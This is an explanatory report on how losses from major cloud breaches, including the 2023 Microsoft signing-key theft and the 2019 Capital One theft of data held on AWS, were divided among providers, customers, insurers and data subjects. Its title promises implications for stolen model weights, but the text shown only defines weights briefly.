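# Who Paid After Major Cloud Key and Data Compromises, and What It Implies for Stolen Model Weights

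## How a loss in the cloud reaches, or fails to reach, the provider

Cloud computing means renting storage and computing power from a company that runs the machines in its own data centres. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on it in 2024, according to *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by the CMA, the UK's competition regulator. A business that uses the cloud stores its records and the personal details of its clients or staff on the provider's machines, often with the secret keys that protect them. An AI developer may also store its model weights there, which are the learned numbers that make up an AI model and allow anyone who copies them to run it.

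It can take years to settle who bears the loss after a theft. The rules come from contract law, negligence and insurance, and mostly predate the cloud. The provider's share of the loss depends on a few contract clauses and on some facts that the parties usually dispute.

### Who is involved and what they lose

Blackbaud, a US company that hosts donor records for charities and schools, had an intruder in its systems for several months in 2020. Blackbaud was the provider, the company that hosts other people's data, keys or models on its own systems. The charities and schools were its customers, the organisations that rent the service. The donors were the data subjects, the individuals whose personal data the customers had stored there. A donor deals with the charity and normally has no contract with the provider, which matters a good deal in lawsuits. Insurers back both the customers and the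 provider, and the provider's shareholders own what is left after it has paid.

The first costs are for investigation and repair. In *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc*, a Delaware Supreme Court ruling on a dispute between Blackbaud and its customers' insurers, Chief Justice Seitz (2026) repeated the list of what the customers had paid for: forensic firms to work out which data had been taken, lawyers to determine which notification laws applied, printing and mailing of notification letters, and credit monitoring. If a thief may have copied passwords or keys, their owner also has to replace them everywhere they were used, and much of that cost is staff time that never appears on an invoice. Compensation to data subjects, regulators' fines and lost business come later, and lost business is harder to prove.

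Payment cannot restore lost secrecy. A customer can change a stolen password but cannot undo the copying of a product design or a set of model weights. The owner may not know the size of the loss for years, because it depends on what the thief does with the copy. Harm to national security has no price. If spies read a government's mail, the public bears the damage and nobody can claim a sum for it in court, so any total in dollars leaves it out.

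### Shared responsibility

Cloud providers do not accept responsibility for every theft from their machines. They usually hold that they and their customers are each responsible for part of security. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS looks after the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides one physical machine among many customers.

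Above that level, the division of responsibility depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual server (AWS's EC2) must patch the operating system and configure the firewall. With the storage service S3, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, but the customer still has to manage its data, including the encryption options, and set permissions for who can read it.

In a provider-side compromise, a failure in the provider's own systems makes the theft possible. One example is the 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key, a secret number that signs login tokens and lets whoever holds it forge them. In a customer-side compromise, the thief gets in through the customer's own settings or credentials. The usual example is the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One's data on AWS.

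When a thief uses a stolen password, the customer has failed to protect it, but the provider may also be at fault for accepting a password alone. In 2024 a thief took data belonging to a string of companies that used Snowflake, a cloud platform for storing data. Snowflake argued that these were separate breaches, each involving the client's own login credentials. Most plaintiffs replied that a critical factor was Snowflake's policies on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In its *Transfer Order* of October 2024, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the cases to a single court and included the limits of Snowflake's "shared responsibility" among the unresolved questions.

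The division of responsibility also binds only those who agreed to it, and the people whose data a cloud customer stores did not. Under the customer agreement that AWS last updated in June 2026, the customer is responsible for configuring the services properly and for everything that happens under its account, "except to the extent caused by our breach of this Agreement".

### What the contract does to a claim

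A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over a set period. AWS caps its liability at what the customer paid, in the twelve months before the liability arose, for the services that gave rise to it. Microsoft's standard agreement for online subscriptions uses the same twelve-month period, as do Snowflake's *Terms of Service*, which double the cap for claims over unauthorised disclosure of customer data. Fees depend on how much storage and computing a customer uses, and have little to do with what the stored material is worth to its owner or to a thief.

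Exclusions can limit what a customer recovers more than the cap does. AWS excludes liability for indirect losses, lost profits and "the value of your content", and Microsoft excludes damages for loss of business information. A customer therefore has to show that a cost counts as direct damage before the cap matters, and may not succeed. *Considerations in Drafting Limitations*, a JD Supra guide for lawyers, raises the possibility that every cost of a data breach falls into a category that such clauses traditionally exclude. One remedy in the guide is a "super cap", a separate limit for breach losses that excludes no category of damage. A customer with enough bargaining power may get one. The standard terms are only a starting point for such customers, and the contracts they negotiate are rarely public.

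An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or its liability to outsiders, and much of the indemnity cover in these contracts protects the provider. AWS customers agree to cover AWS against outsiders' claims concerning their use of the services, and Snowflake's customers agree to cover Snowflake against claims relating to the data they store. The liability caps do not apply to either promise. Neither clause has an express exception for a theft that the provider's own failure made possible, though a court might well refuse to apply it to such a theft. The New Zealand Government's *Terms and conditions for negotiating contracts for public cloud services* warns its agencies that such contracts often leave the customer's liability to the provider unlimited.

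### The routes to the provider

To claim under the contract, a customer must point to a promise the provider broke and a loss that resulted. A vague promise makes this harder. AWS, for example, undertakes to implement "reasonable and appropriate measures" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. The contract's liability cap and exclusions then rule out most of what the customer could still recover, unless the provider's conduct was so bad that the law does not let it limit its liability. Snowflake's terms give gross negligence and intentional misconduct as examples of such conduct.

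People whose data was stolen can sue the provider in a **consumer class action**. They have no contract with the provider, so no liability cap binds them, but they must persuade a court that the provider still owed them a duty of care. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed Consumers Duty of Care* (2024) reports that a federal court in California twice let such a negligence claim against the cloud company Accellion past a motion to dismiss, although only two of the original eleven counts survived the first round. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that negligence claims against Snowflake have also gone forward. These rulings let the cases continue but don't decide who was at fault. The route closes if the court finds no duty or refuses to let the plaintiffs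 sue as a class, or if the plaintiffs sign a release, a settlement term that gives up their claims against a named party whether or not that party paid.

A regulator can fine the provider if a statute covers something the provider did, which may be what it told people after the breach rather than its weak security. Blackbaud paid $3 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator, the SEC, that it had misled investors about its breach (SEC, 2023). The provider pays no fine if no statute applies or if the regulator settles for promises of better conduct. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took no money from Blackbaud. Fines go to the state, so they add to the provider's costs without reducing anyone else's.

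An insurer that pays a cloud customer's claim can then sue whoever caused the loss, a right called **subrogation**. Anything that would have limited the customer's own claim also limits the insurer's. When Seitz revived the insurers' contract claims against Blackbaud, the opinion left the company free to invoke its contractual limits on damages later in the case.

A provider bears some costs whether or not anyone sues. It starts paying for investigation, repairs and lawyers on the first day, and only its own insurance shifts any of that expense to someone else. By the end of 2024, Blackbaud had recorded $175.1 million of expense from the 2020 attack, including settlements, and had recovered $50 million from insurers, according to the notes to its accounts as reproduced on the filings site CapEdge. The expense total excludes what the company spent on strengthening its security.

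A fall in the share price hurts shareholders directly, but they can generally sue over it only if the company made a misleading statement. If the company funds a settlement, the money comes out of a business they own. Customers can leave without proving anything, but the CMA found that less than 1 percent switch cloud provider in a year, held back by the fees for moving data out and by technical differences between providers. That figure describes ordinary years, and a serious theft might raise it. A count of switchers would also miss customers who stay but move some of their spending elsewhere.

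### The loss ledger

A loss ledger is a table that lists each cost of an incident, who first bore it, and who bore it in the end. Recording the first and final bearers separately prevents double counting, because an insurance payment or court award moves a loss from one party to another without changing the total.

Suppose a theft from a cloud provider's systems costs a customer $100 million. The customer's insurer pays $60 million and then sues the provider, whose contract with the customer caps its liability at $5 million.

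| Stage (millions of dollars) | Customer | Insurer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the theft | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After the insurer pays 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| After the insurer recovers the capped 5 | 40 | 55 | 5 |

Even if the insurer has a strong case for the full $60 million, it can collect only $5 million, because that is the most its policyholder could have collected. The customer cannot sue for its remaining $40 million either, since the cap covers all claims under the contract together and the insurer has used it up. If the policy or the law entitled the customer to be repaid first from the recovery, the final row would be 35, 60 and 5. The provider bears 5 percent of the loss however the customer and insurer divide the recovery.

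Data subjects can change that result by suing the provider. Suppose $20 million of the $100 million is compensation to them, and they win it from the provider instead of the customer. The customer's own loss is then $80 million, of which the insurer still pays $60 million. After the insurer recovers its $5 million from the provider, the customer has borne $20 million, the insurer $55 million and the provider $25 million. If the provider can then enforce an uncapped indemnity, the customer pays it $20 million, and the losses are again those in the final row of the table. Much the same would have happened if the customer had paid the data subjects itself and obtained a release that also named the provider, because the provider would never have faced their suit.

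The example is simpler than any real case. It leaves out the provider's own repair bill and any fine, both of which would add rows to the ledger. A real ledger also has rows for lost secrecy and harm to national security. These rows have no figures, but that does not mean the losses are zero.

Settlements can also leave it unclear who bore the loss. The *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with people whose data the thief took names only Advance Auto Parts, a car-parts retailer and Snowflake customer, and its affiliate as defendants. The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Amended Order Granting Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action* records a fund of $10 million. Seven months later, the same court's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) permanently ended those claimants' case against Snowflake too. The order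 contains nothing about money, so Snowflake may have paid nothing or reimbursed part of the fund under a private agreement. In a case like this, the ledger can record who signed and how large the fund was, but it has to leave the final payer blank.

Business customers' claims leave even fewer public records. Around 260 of Blackbaud's customers asked it to reimburse their expenses. In its accounts, Blackbaud describes every request as resolved or abandoned and mentions settlements of customer claims, but gives no figure for any one customer. Snowflake's terms require both sides to keep disputes confidential and send most disputes with US customers to private arbitration. A provider can also settle a complaint with a credit against next year's bill, and if the credit is small relative to its revenue, investors may never see it listed separately. The absence of a public lawsuit is therefore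 weak evidence that the provider gave its customers nothing. It is weakest for the largest customers, which have the most leverage to negotiate a quiet discount, though it isn't evidence that they received one.

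## The stolen Microsoft signing key, 2023

In May and June 2023 a hacking group read the email of senior US officials, using login tokens that it had forged with a stolen Microsoft key. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and says it is based in China and engages in espionage. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, investigated major hacks and could make recommendations but not punish anyone. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that a series of errors at Microsoft had let it succeed.

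This was one of the clearest provider-side compromises. Customers' passwords and settings played no part in it, so it was hard to argue that customers shared responsibility. If providers normally pay for their own failures, Microsoft should have paid for this one.

### How an old consumer key opened business mailboxes

When someone logs in to webmail, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a small piece of data that names the user and carries a digital signature. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox without requiring the password again. Microsoft makes these signatures with its signing key, so a thief who has the key can sign fake tokens and open mailboxes without a password.

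Microsoft ran two identity systems with separate keys. One was more than 20 years old and served consumer accounts such as Hotmail, while the other served businesses and government agencies. The stolen key belonged to the consumer system, so it should not have given access to business mailboxes.

The key should also have been out of service. Microsoft created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed this when work to harden the consumer system ran into difficulties. Providers replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft's business system replaced its keys automatically, but staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and not often. Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys after a major cloud outage in 2021 that it linked to the manual process. It had no alert to warn staff about old keys still in use.

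The barrier between the two systems failed for a different reason, described in Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). Customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account, so in September 2018 Microsoft began publishing a single list of the information needed to check both kinds of signature. The software it gave developers for checking signatures confirmed that a signature was genuine, but not that the key came from the right system. Microsoft's documentation left that second check to the developers. When Microsoft's mail team switched to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that the software performed both checks. From then on, business mailboxes accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

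With the key and the flaw, Storm-0558 could forge tokens that opened essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft kept no database of the tokens it had issued, so the mail system could not check whether a token had come from Microsoft. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that the consumer key worked on business mail, but guesses that the group found out by trial and error.

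If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have been invalid before the mail system acquired the flaw. Other providers had taken precautions that Microsoft had not. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google had rebuilt its identity system after a 2009 hack so that it could detect tokens it had never issued, and AWS and Oracle gave each customer separate keys. A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the provider took less than reasonable care, and its competitors' practices are good evidence of what was reasonable.

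Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when it was made and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and assigned a team to each. The teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would now notice if it did.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how Storm-0558 got the key. By this account, a program crashed in April 2021, the automatic snapshot of its memory accidentally included the key, and staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's hacked account. Microsoft soon realised that it had no snapshot containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November but did not correct the public post until March 2024.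 Its leading hypothesis is still that the key left the secure area through some operational error and that the group took it through the engineer's account. The group did break into Microsoft's network in 2021, but no direct evidence connects that intrusion to the key.

The missing explanation itself harms customers, because they cannot tell whether Microsoft has closed the gap or whether the group took other keys.

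### What the victims lost and how they investigated

The group got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts connected with them. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing that June. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It may have had access for longer, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

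The State Department discovered the theft, a failure in Microsoft's own systems, using a log it had paid Microsoft extra for. The log came with a premium licence and recorded every access to a mailbox, and the department's security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries. The alert went off on 16 June 2023, and the department contacted Microsoft the same day. Few if any of the other victims had bought the licence. The licence alone would not have been enough, because the log is huge and few organisations analysed it closely. The State Department had spent three years learning what normal access looked like.

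The other victims had much less log data. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that the group had accessed its email. It collected the affected staff's devices, temporarily suspended their mailboxes and asked for the logs. Microsoft turned on premium logging but could not supply the same records for the preceding weeks, because it had never collected them for customers without the licence. Microsoft first told the department that the group had taken data on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June.

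Microsoft initially suspected that the group was stealing tokens from users' own devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. On that advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could, which turned out to be wasted effort.

The public sector also did much of the work of notifying victims. Microsoft sent warnings by email, text message and app notification, but some recipients took them for spam. Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, and the FBI told him a month later what had happened. The FBI eventually arranged to contact every account owner it had identified.

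The victims and the investigating agencies have not published a total for their costs. Most of these costs were for public employees' working time, and there is no sign that Microsoft reimbursed the victims or the agencies.

### What Microsoft did in response

Microsoft acted quickly once it understood the threat. It began an overnight investigation on 26 June and gave the incident its highest urgency rating the next day. By 3 July it had revoked the key, blocked the method of attack, fixed the flaw in the mail system and replaced its other signing keys. Storm-0558 almost immediately went back to phishing to try to regain access to the mailboxes it had lost, which suggests that the fixes worked. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Microsoft's help was critical to understanding the attack, and the board thanked the company for its full cooperation.

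Microsoft also gave up some revenue. Critics attacked it for charging extra for the logs that could have exposed the intrusion, according to SC Media's *Microsoft finally expands free logging to all federal clients*. Within weeks, Microsoft promised wider access. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* attributes the change to talks with customers and with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The worldwide roll-out began in September 2023. In early 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that every federal agency using Microsoft's audit service would get the expanded logs, whatever licence it held. Microsoft also doubled the standard storage period to 180 days, roughly the minimum the board recommended soon afterwards.

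These concessions meant that Microsoft paid for extra storage and lost some sales of premium licences. The total cost is unknown and may be modest, since customers could still have other reasons to buy the licence.

The largest expense was probably the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that Microsoft launched in November 2023 and expanded the following May. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credited Microsoft with significant effort to clear out outdated technology. Bloomberg's *SharePoint Hacks Turn Up Heat on Microsoft’s Cyber Overhaul* (2025) reports that Microsoft called the programme the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Three months after publishing a progress report on the programme, Microsoft accused three Chinese groups of hacks involving SharePoint, its document-sharing software.

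There seems to be no public figure for what the programme cost. Even the total would overstate the loss from the stolen key, because the programme also dealt with the weaknesses behind a separate attack, disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate email. Some of the work was also overdue. Microsoft had saved money for years by not automating the replacement of consumer keys, so the later expense is only partly a loss caused by the theft. Even so, a project on this scale could easily have cost more than all of the victims' investigations combined, and a tally of fines and settlements would leave it out.

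### The chief executive's pay

The only exact sum connected with the episode is a cut to the cash bonus of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024), he qualified for $10.66 million for the year to June 2024 and received $5.2 million. He had asked the directors for a cut to reflect his personal accountability for security. The proxy statement attributes the cut to the general threat from cyberattacks and does not single out the stolen key. NBC Los Angeles links the cut to US government criticism after a security incident.

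Nadella's total pay still rose despite the theft, from $48.5 million to $79.1 million. The directors had kept the target value of his stock award at $50 million, but its reported value rose from $39.2 million to $71.2 million, largely because accounting rules value such awards using the share price, which had gone up.

For a tally of losses, who received the money matters more than the amount. Microsoft kept the $5.46 million in pay that Nadella gave up, and none of it went to a victim. The cut therefore reduced Microsoft's costs by about as much as the company earned in half an hour that year.

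The other four executives listed in the proxy statement received their full bonuses. From the following year, security counted for 10 percent of the chief executive's cash bonus and about a sixth of the other executives' bonuses. At Nadella's 2024 target, that 10 percent would be $750,000. The measures for the much larger stock award include revenue growth but not security. In October 2026 Nadella's pay dipped to $90.6 million, which *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributed to weaker Xbox revenue.

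### The political response

About two weeks after Microsoft disclosed the intrusion, the Democratic senator Ron Wyden demanded that the government hold the company responsible. Wyden (2023) wrote to CISA, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He wanted CISA to have the review board investigate, the Justice Department to examine whether Microsoft had broken federal law, and the FTC to open its own investigation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for probe in Microsoft breach* (2023). Wyden argued that Microsoft had probably failed to keep the key in a secure hardware vault. Microsoft had blamed its customers for the same failing after SolarWinds, an earlier Russian hacking campaign against federal agencies, according to *Wyden Requests Federal Agencies Investigate Lax Cybersecurity Practices by Microsoft*, from the senator's office.

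Only the request for a review is known to have had any result. The government announced the board's inquiry in August 2023, and the resulting report called for an overhaul of Microsoft's security culture. The other two requests don't seem to have led to a public case. Wyden reminded the FTC of the 2023 request in a later letter about a ransomware attack on the hospital company Ascension.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) also asked Microsoft in May to testify, and Brad Smith, the company's president, appeared at a hearing in June. Smith accepted responsibility for every failing the board had listed. That admission could help a plaintiff in court, but the hearing itself did Microsoft no harm beyond embarrassment and the time spent preparing.

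The board had recommended that CISA check every year which security practices the major providers had adopted and publish the results, including the name of any provider that refused to answer. The board could no longer press for this after January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one.

### The loss ledger

| Cost | Who first bore it | Who bore it in the end | Amount |
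|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' own investigations | The 22 organisations | Apparently the same, with taxpayers paying for the agencies | Not published |
| Work by the FBI, CISA and UK authorities | Governments | Taxpayers | Not published |
| Lost secrecy of official and private email | Governments and account owners | The same, and the public | No price |
| Microsoft's inquiry and repairs | Microsoft | Its shareholders | Not published |
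| Wider free logging | Microsoft | Its shareholders, unless prices rose to cover it | Not published |
| Secure Future Initiative, in part | Microsoft | Its shareholders, unless prices rose to cover it | Not published |
| Fines, damages and contract penalties | None known | None known | None known |

The evidence behind the last row is uneven, and is strongest for federal business and federal enforcement. *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft*, from Senator Wyden's office, states that the company's security record has had no impact on its federal contracts, and blames this on Microsoft's market dominance and inaction by government agencies. Wyden is a critic of Microsoft and gives no contract figures there. But he had been pressing for penalties since 2023, and would have had good reason to cite one as a precedent if there had been one.

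Shareholders have since sued Microsoft over other matters. The Next Web's *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* describes one case and notes that such suits often follow a sharp fall in the share price. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* covers suits against Microsoft executives over disclosures about AI training. Investors had little reason to complain after the key theft, since Microsoft's shares returned 32 percent in the year to June 2024, compared with 23 percent for the S&P 500. That year covers both the disclosure and the board's report.

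The evidence about customers is the most limited. No lawsuit or contract penalty over the key has attracted much notice, but Microsoft could have settled privately with one of the 22 affected organisations.

### Why Microsoft's visible bill was small

One explanation is that the harm from espionage has no market price. That is true of the stolen emails, but the victims also spent money on forensic work and staff time, the kinds of expense that Blackbaud's customers asked their provider to refund. Here the sums were probably too small to justify a dispute. The State Department found 13 affected accounts, and no victim had to mail notices to millions of people.

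Another explanation is that the main victims were governments, which may not want to discuss in open court what a foreign spy has read. This explains little by itself, because governments also had the best means of making Microsoft pay. They can investigate, write tougher terms into the next contract or buy from someone else. The victims also included three think tanks, three private companies, four educational institutions and hundreds of owners of personal accounts. The account owners would have faced other obstacles, because they had directly accepted the terms of Microsoft's consumer services and a court would have asked what concrete harm they suffered from having their mail read.

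The contract may have discouraged claims, though probably not because of its liability cap. Microsoft's standard cap is a year's fees. A department that buys email for tens of thousands of staff very likely pays more in a year than it spent investigating a dozen or so mailboxes, so a claim for those expenses would have fitted under the cap. The exclusion of damages for lost business information and the need to identify a specific broken promise are more serious obstacles. Large agencies also negotiate their own terms, which may differ. Without a known claim, there is no way to tell how much the contract protected Microsoft.

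Customers' difficulty in leaving is a better explanation, but only for why Microsoft didn't lose business. Its cloud revenue grew 23 percent to $137.4 billion in the fiscal year that began ten days before it disclosed the intrusion. That growth could have come from either captive or satisfied customers, and demand for AI was also pushing up cloud sales. The total also doesn't show how many agencies considered leaving and gave up. Wyden's view that dominance protected the company is plausible and fits how rarely cloud customers switch, but the revenue figures don't prove it.

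Lock-in does not stop a regulator from imposing a fine, but there may have been no law that clearly covered what Microsoft did. Blackbaud paid the SEC for misleading investors about its breach. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is its post about the crash snapshot, which it left uncorrected for six months after its own investigators had abandoned the claim. Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers had relied on the post to judge their own risk. A securities regulator would have had to show that the errors mattered to investors, which is much harder when the share price is rising.

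The thief's restraint probably did more than any of this to keep costs down. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 limited its targets, weighing the information it wanted against the chance of being caught. The key would have opened nearly any mailbox on the service, but the group chose 22 organisations. A criminal gang with the same key could have copied the mail of thousands of companies and sold it or demanded ransoms. Microsoft would then have faced class actions, claims from business customers and suits by their insurers for the same errors.

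## Capital One on Amazon Web Services, 2019

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon software engineer, copied data on about 98 million Americans and 6 million Canadians that the US bank Capital One kept on AWS. The theft led to more than 60 lawsuits in the United States alone, whereas the theft of Microsoft's key led to no notable ones. Webster, Siegel, Riebel and colleagues' *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2022), filed by the victims' lawyers, dates the first Capital One suit to just after the bank announced the theft on 29 July. Capital One has since paid or agreed to pay about $295 million in penalties and settlements. Amazon is not known to have contributed, although it is still a defendant in Quebec.

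### How Thompson got in

Capital One ran a web application firewall, a program that filters traffic to a website, on a virtual server that it rented from AWS. Thompson wrote software to scan for AWS customers whose misconfigured firewalls accepted commands from outside, according to Finextra's *Appeals court rules Capital One hacker's sentence was too light*, and Capital One was one of those customers.

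The error let Thompson send requests through the firewall as though they came from the bank's own server, a technique called server-side request forgery. A server on AWS can look up information about itself at an internal address called the metadata service, including temporary credentials that its programs use to identify themselves to other AWS services. The metadata service gave the credentials to the firewall, which passed them to Thompson.

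Capital One had given the credentials permission to list and read files in its storage, which a firewall would not normally need. Thompson copied the files on 22 and 23 March. Capital One had encrypted its data, but the same access allowed Thompson to decrypt it. The bank did not notice for almost four months, until an outsider sent it a link to a post on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Most of the files came from credit card applications and held names, addresses, incomes and credit scores. The files also included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. In January 2021 Capital One found about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers Thompson had accessed. But the most sensitive data concerned only about 0.2 percent of the Americans affected, which limited what the rest could plausibly claim.

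Thompson had left Amazon in 2016 and did not need an employee's access. US prosecutors said the same method worked against more than 30 organisations.

### The bank's settings and Amazon's design

Senator Ron Wyden, who later pressed for action against Microsoft, wrote to Amazon about the breach in August 2019. In its reply, Amazon blamed the firewall that Capital One had installed and permissions that were probably broader than the bank had intended. AWS's shared responsibility model makes customers responsible for both. If Capital One had set up either one correctly, Thompson would have taken little or no data.

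Critics replied that Amazon's design let one customer mistake do far too much damage. Its metadata service gave out credentials in response to any request sent from the server, even one triggered by an outsider. Google's and Microsoft's equivalent services required each request to include a special header, a line of text that an attacker working through a firewall usually cannot add. In October 2019 Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, another Democratic senator, drew this comparison in a letter asking the FTC to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law. Amazon called the accusation baseless. No public FTC case seems to have followed.

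Amazon released a second version of the metadata service that November. The new version gave credentials only to programs that sent a short-lived token, which they had to obtain with a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. Amazon described the change as an extra layer of defence against customers' errors. The old version kept working, so customers were protected only if they switched.

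The new version shows that a safer design was feasible and did not take years to build. This evidence would have been of limited use in court, because US federal rules bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from fixing faults. Competitors' practices are better evidence against Amazon, as they were against Microsoft.

The number of victims could support blaming either Amazon or its customers. If 30 organisations made a similar mistake, the product may have made that mistake too easy. But nearly all of AWS's vast number of customers were unaffected. On balance, the compromise was on the customer's side, and Amazon's design made it worse. Capital One controlled two settings that could each have prevented the theft, and Amazon controlled a third safeguard that probably would have.

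In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million (*Capital One to Settle 2019 Data Breach Class Action Lawsuit for $190 Million*, 2022). The OCC alleged unsafe or unsound practices in moving customer information to AWS, according to Moore & Van Allen. On that view, a bank that moves its data to another company's machines must still manage the risk itself. US bank regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks, but Amazon paid no part of this penalty.

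### The claims against Amazon

A federal court in Virginia took charge of the US lawsuits. In the main complaint, filed in March 2020, the plaintiffs accused both companies of negligence, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness they should pay for), breach of contract and violations of state law. Each company asked Judge Anthony Trenga to dismiss the whole case, arguing that the plaintiffs had suffered no legally recognised harm, that the companies had not caused any such harm, and that Virginia law imposed no duty to safeguard personal information.

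Trenga rejected most of these arguments in September 2020. In July 2021 Amazon asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the remaining claims. According to Webster and colleagues, it argued that it owed the plaintiffs no duty of care and could not be liable for unjust enrichment or under the state statutes. So negligence, unjust enrichment and at least some of the statutory claims had evidently survived the 2020 ruling. The plaintiffs sought judgment for breach of contract only against Capital One, whose privacy notice contained promises about security.

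The negligence claim mattered most to Amazon because no liability cap applied to that claim. Trenga had held that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, showed that Capital One had assumed a duty of care. He later asked the Virginia Supreme Court whether state law recognised such a duty, but the court declined to answer. It was harder to argue that Amazon had a duty, because it had dealt with the bank and not with the bank's applicants.

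Capital One also argued that nobody could prove Thompson had passed the data to anyone else before the arrest. If that was right, the fraud some plaintiffs suffered must have had another source. The plaintiffs disputed this and offered evidence of fraud against one of their representatives, Gary Zielicke. As with Storm-0558, what the thief did with the copy greatly affected what the victims could claim.

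The parties settled before Trenga ruled on the motions for summary judgment, the request to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, or Capital One's challenge to the court's jurisdiction, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). No US court ruled on whether Amazon had been negligent. The case therefore shows later plaintiffs that a claim against a cloud provider can survive a motion to dismiss, but not whether that claim would have won.

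### Who paid the settlement

The settlement agreement, attached to Webster and colleagues' memorandum, is between the plaintiffs and Capital One. Amazon did not sign it and took on no obligations under it. The agreement defines the settlement fund as $190 million "that Capital One shall pay", with $15 million due soon after preliminary approval and $175 million once the settlement became final. If the deal had collapsed, any remaining money would have gone back to Capital One. Capital One was the only party that could cancel the agreement and the only one that promised to change its security practices.

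Amazon nevertheless got the same protection as the bank. The agreement names Amazon as a released party and an "intended third-party beneficiary" of the release, so Amazon can enforce the release without being a party to the agreement. About 98 million people, except those who opted out, gave up every claim against Amazon that arose from the breach. Several of Snowflake's customers later obtained the same kind of release for Snowflake.

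Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, nevertheless lists a $95 million penalty against Amazon. According to its entry, the two companies agreed together to pay the $190 million but did not disclose how they would divide it. The entry states, "Here we assume it was divided evenly."

The $95 million is half of a known total and has no other basis. The agreement names one payer, so there was no undisclosed division of the payment for the database to estimate. Dividing the total this way can be reasonable when several defendants sign a settlement and promise a joint sum. The release of claims against Amazon does not prove that it paid either. Adding up the database's entries to see what breaches cost cloud providers would therefore include $95 million that no document shows Amazon paid.

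Amazon could still have reimbursed the bank privately. The clause making the settlement the entire agreement "among the Parties" applies only to the plaintiffs and Capital One, so it does not rule out a separate deal between the bank and Amazon. The release does not cover any claim Capital One had against Amazon. According to a court filing quoted in American Banker's *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for $190 million*, the plaintiffs and Capital One signed the preliminary term sheet, and Capital One and Amazon both denied liability. The evidence therefore establishes who owed the victims the money, but leaves a small chance that someone else bore part of it.

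Capital One had good reason to pay for Amazon's release, even if Amazon contributed nothing. If the plaintiffs had settled with the bank alone and then won against Amazon, Amazon could have tried to recover the money from the bank. Capital One was large enough to negotiate its own terms with AWS, and those terms are not public. If they included an indemnity like the one in AWS's standard agreement, the bank could have had to cover Amazon's losses as well as its own settlement. Including Amazon in the release allowed the bank to close the whole matter for one known sum.

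The plaintiffs' lawyers may also have thought the claim against Amazon was worth little. They had a basis for judging it, since they had questioned dozens of the two companies' witnesses and reviewed more than 350,000 of their documents. But a plaintiff who expects one defendant to pay in full has little reason to care whether the other contributes, and Capital One could easily afford $190 million. The release is therefore weak evidence about how strong the claim was.

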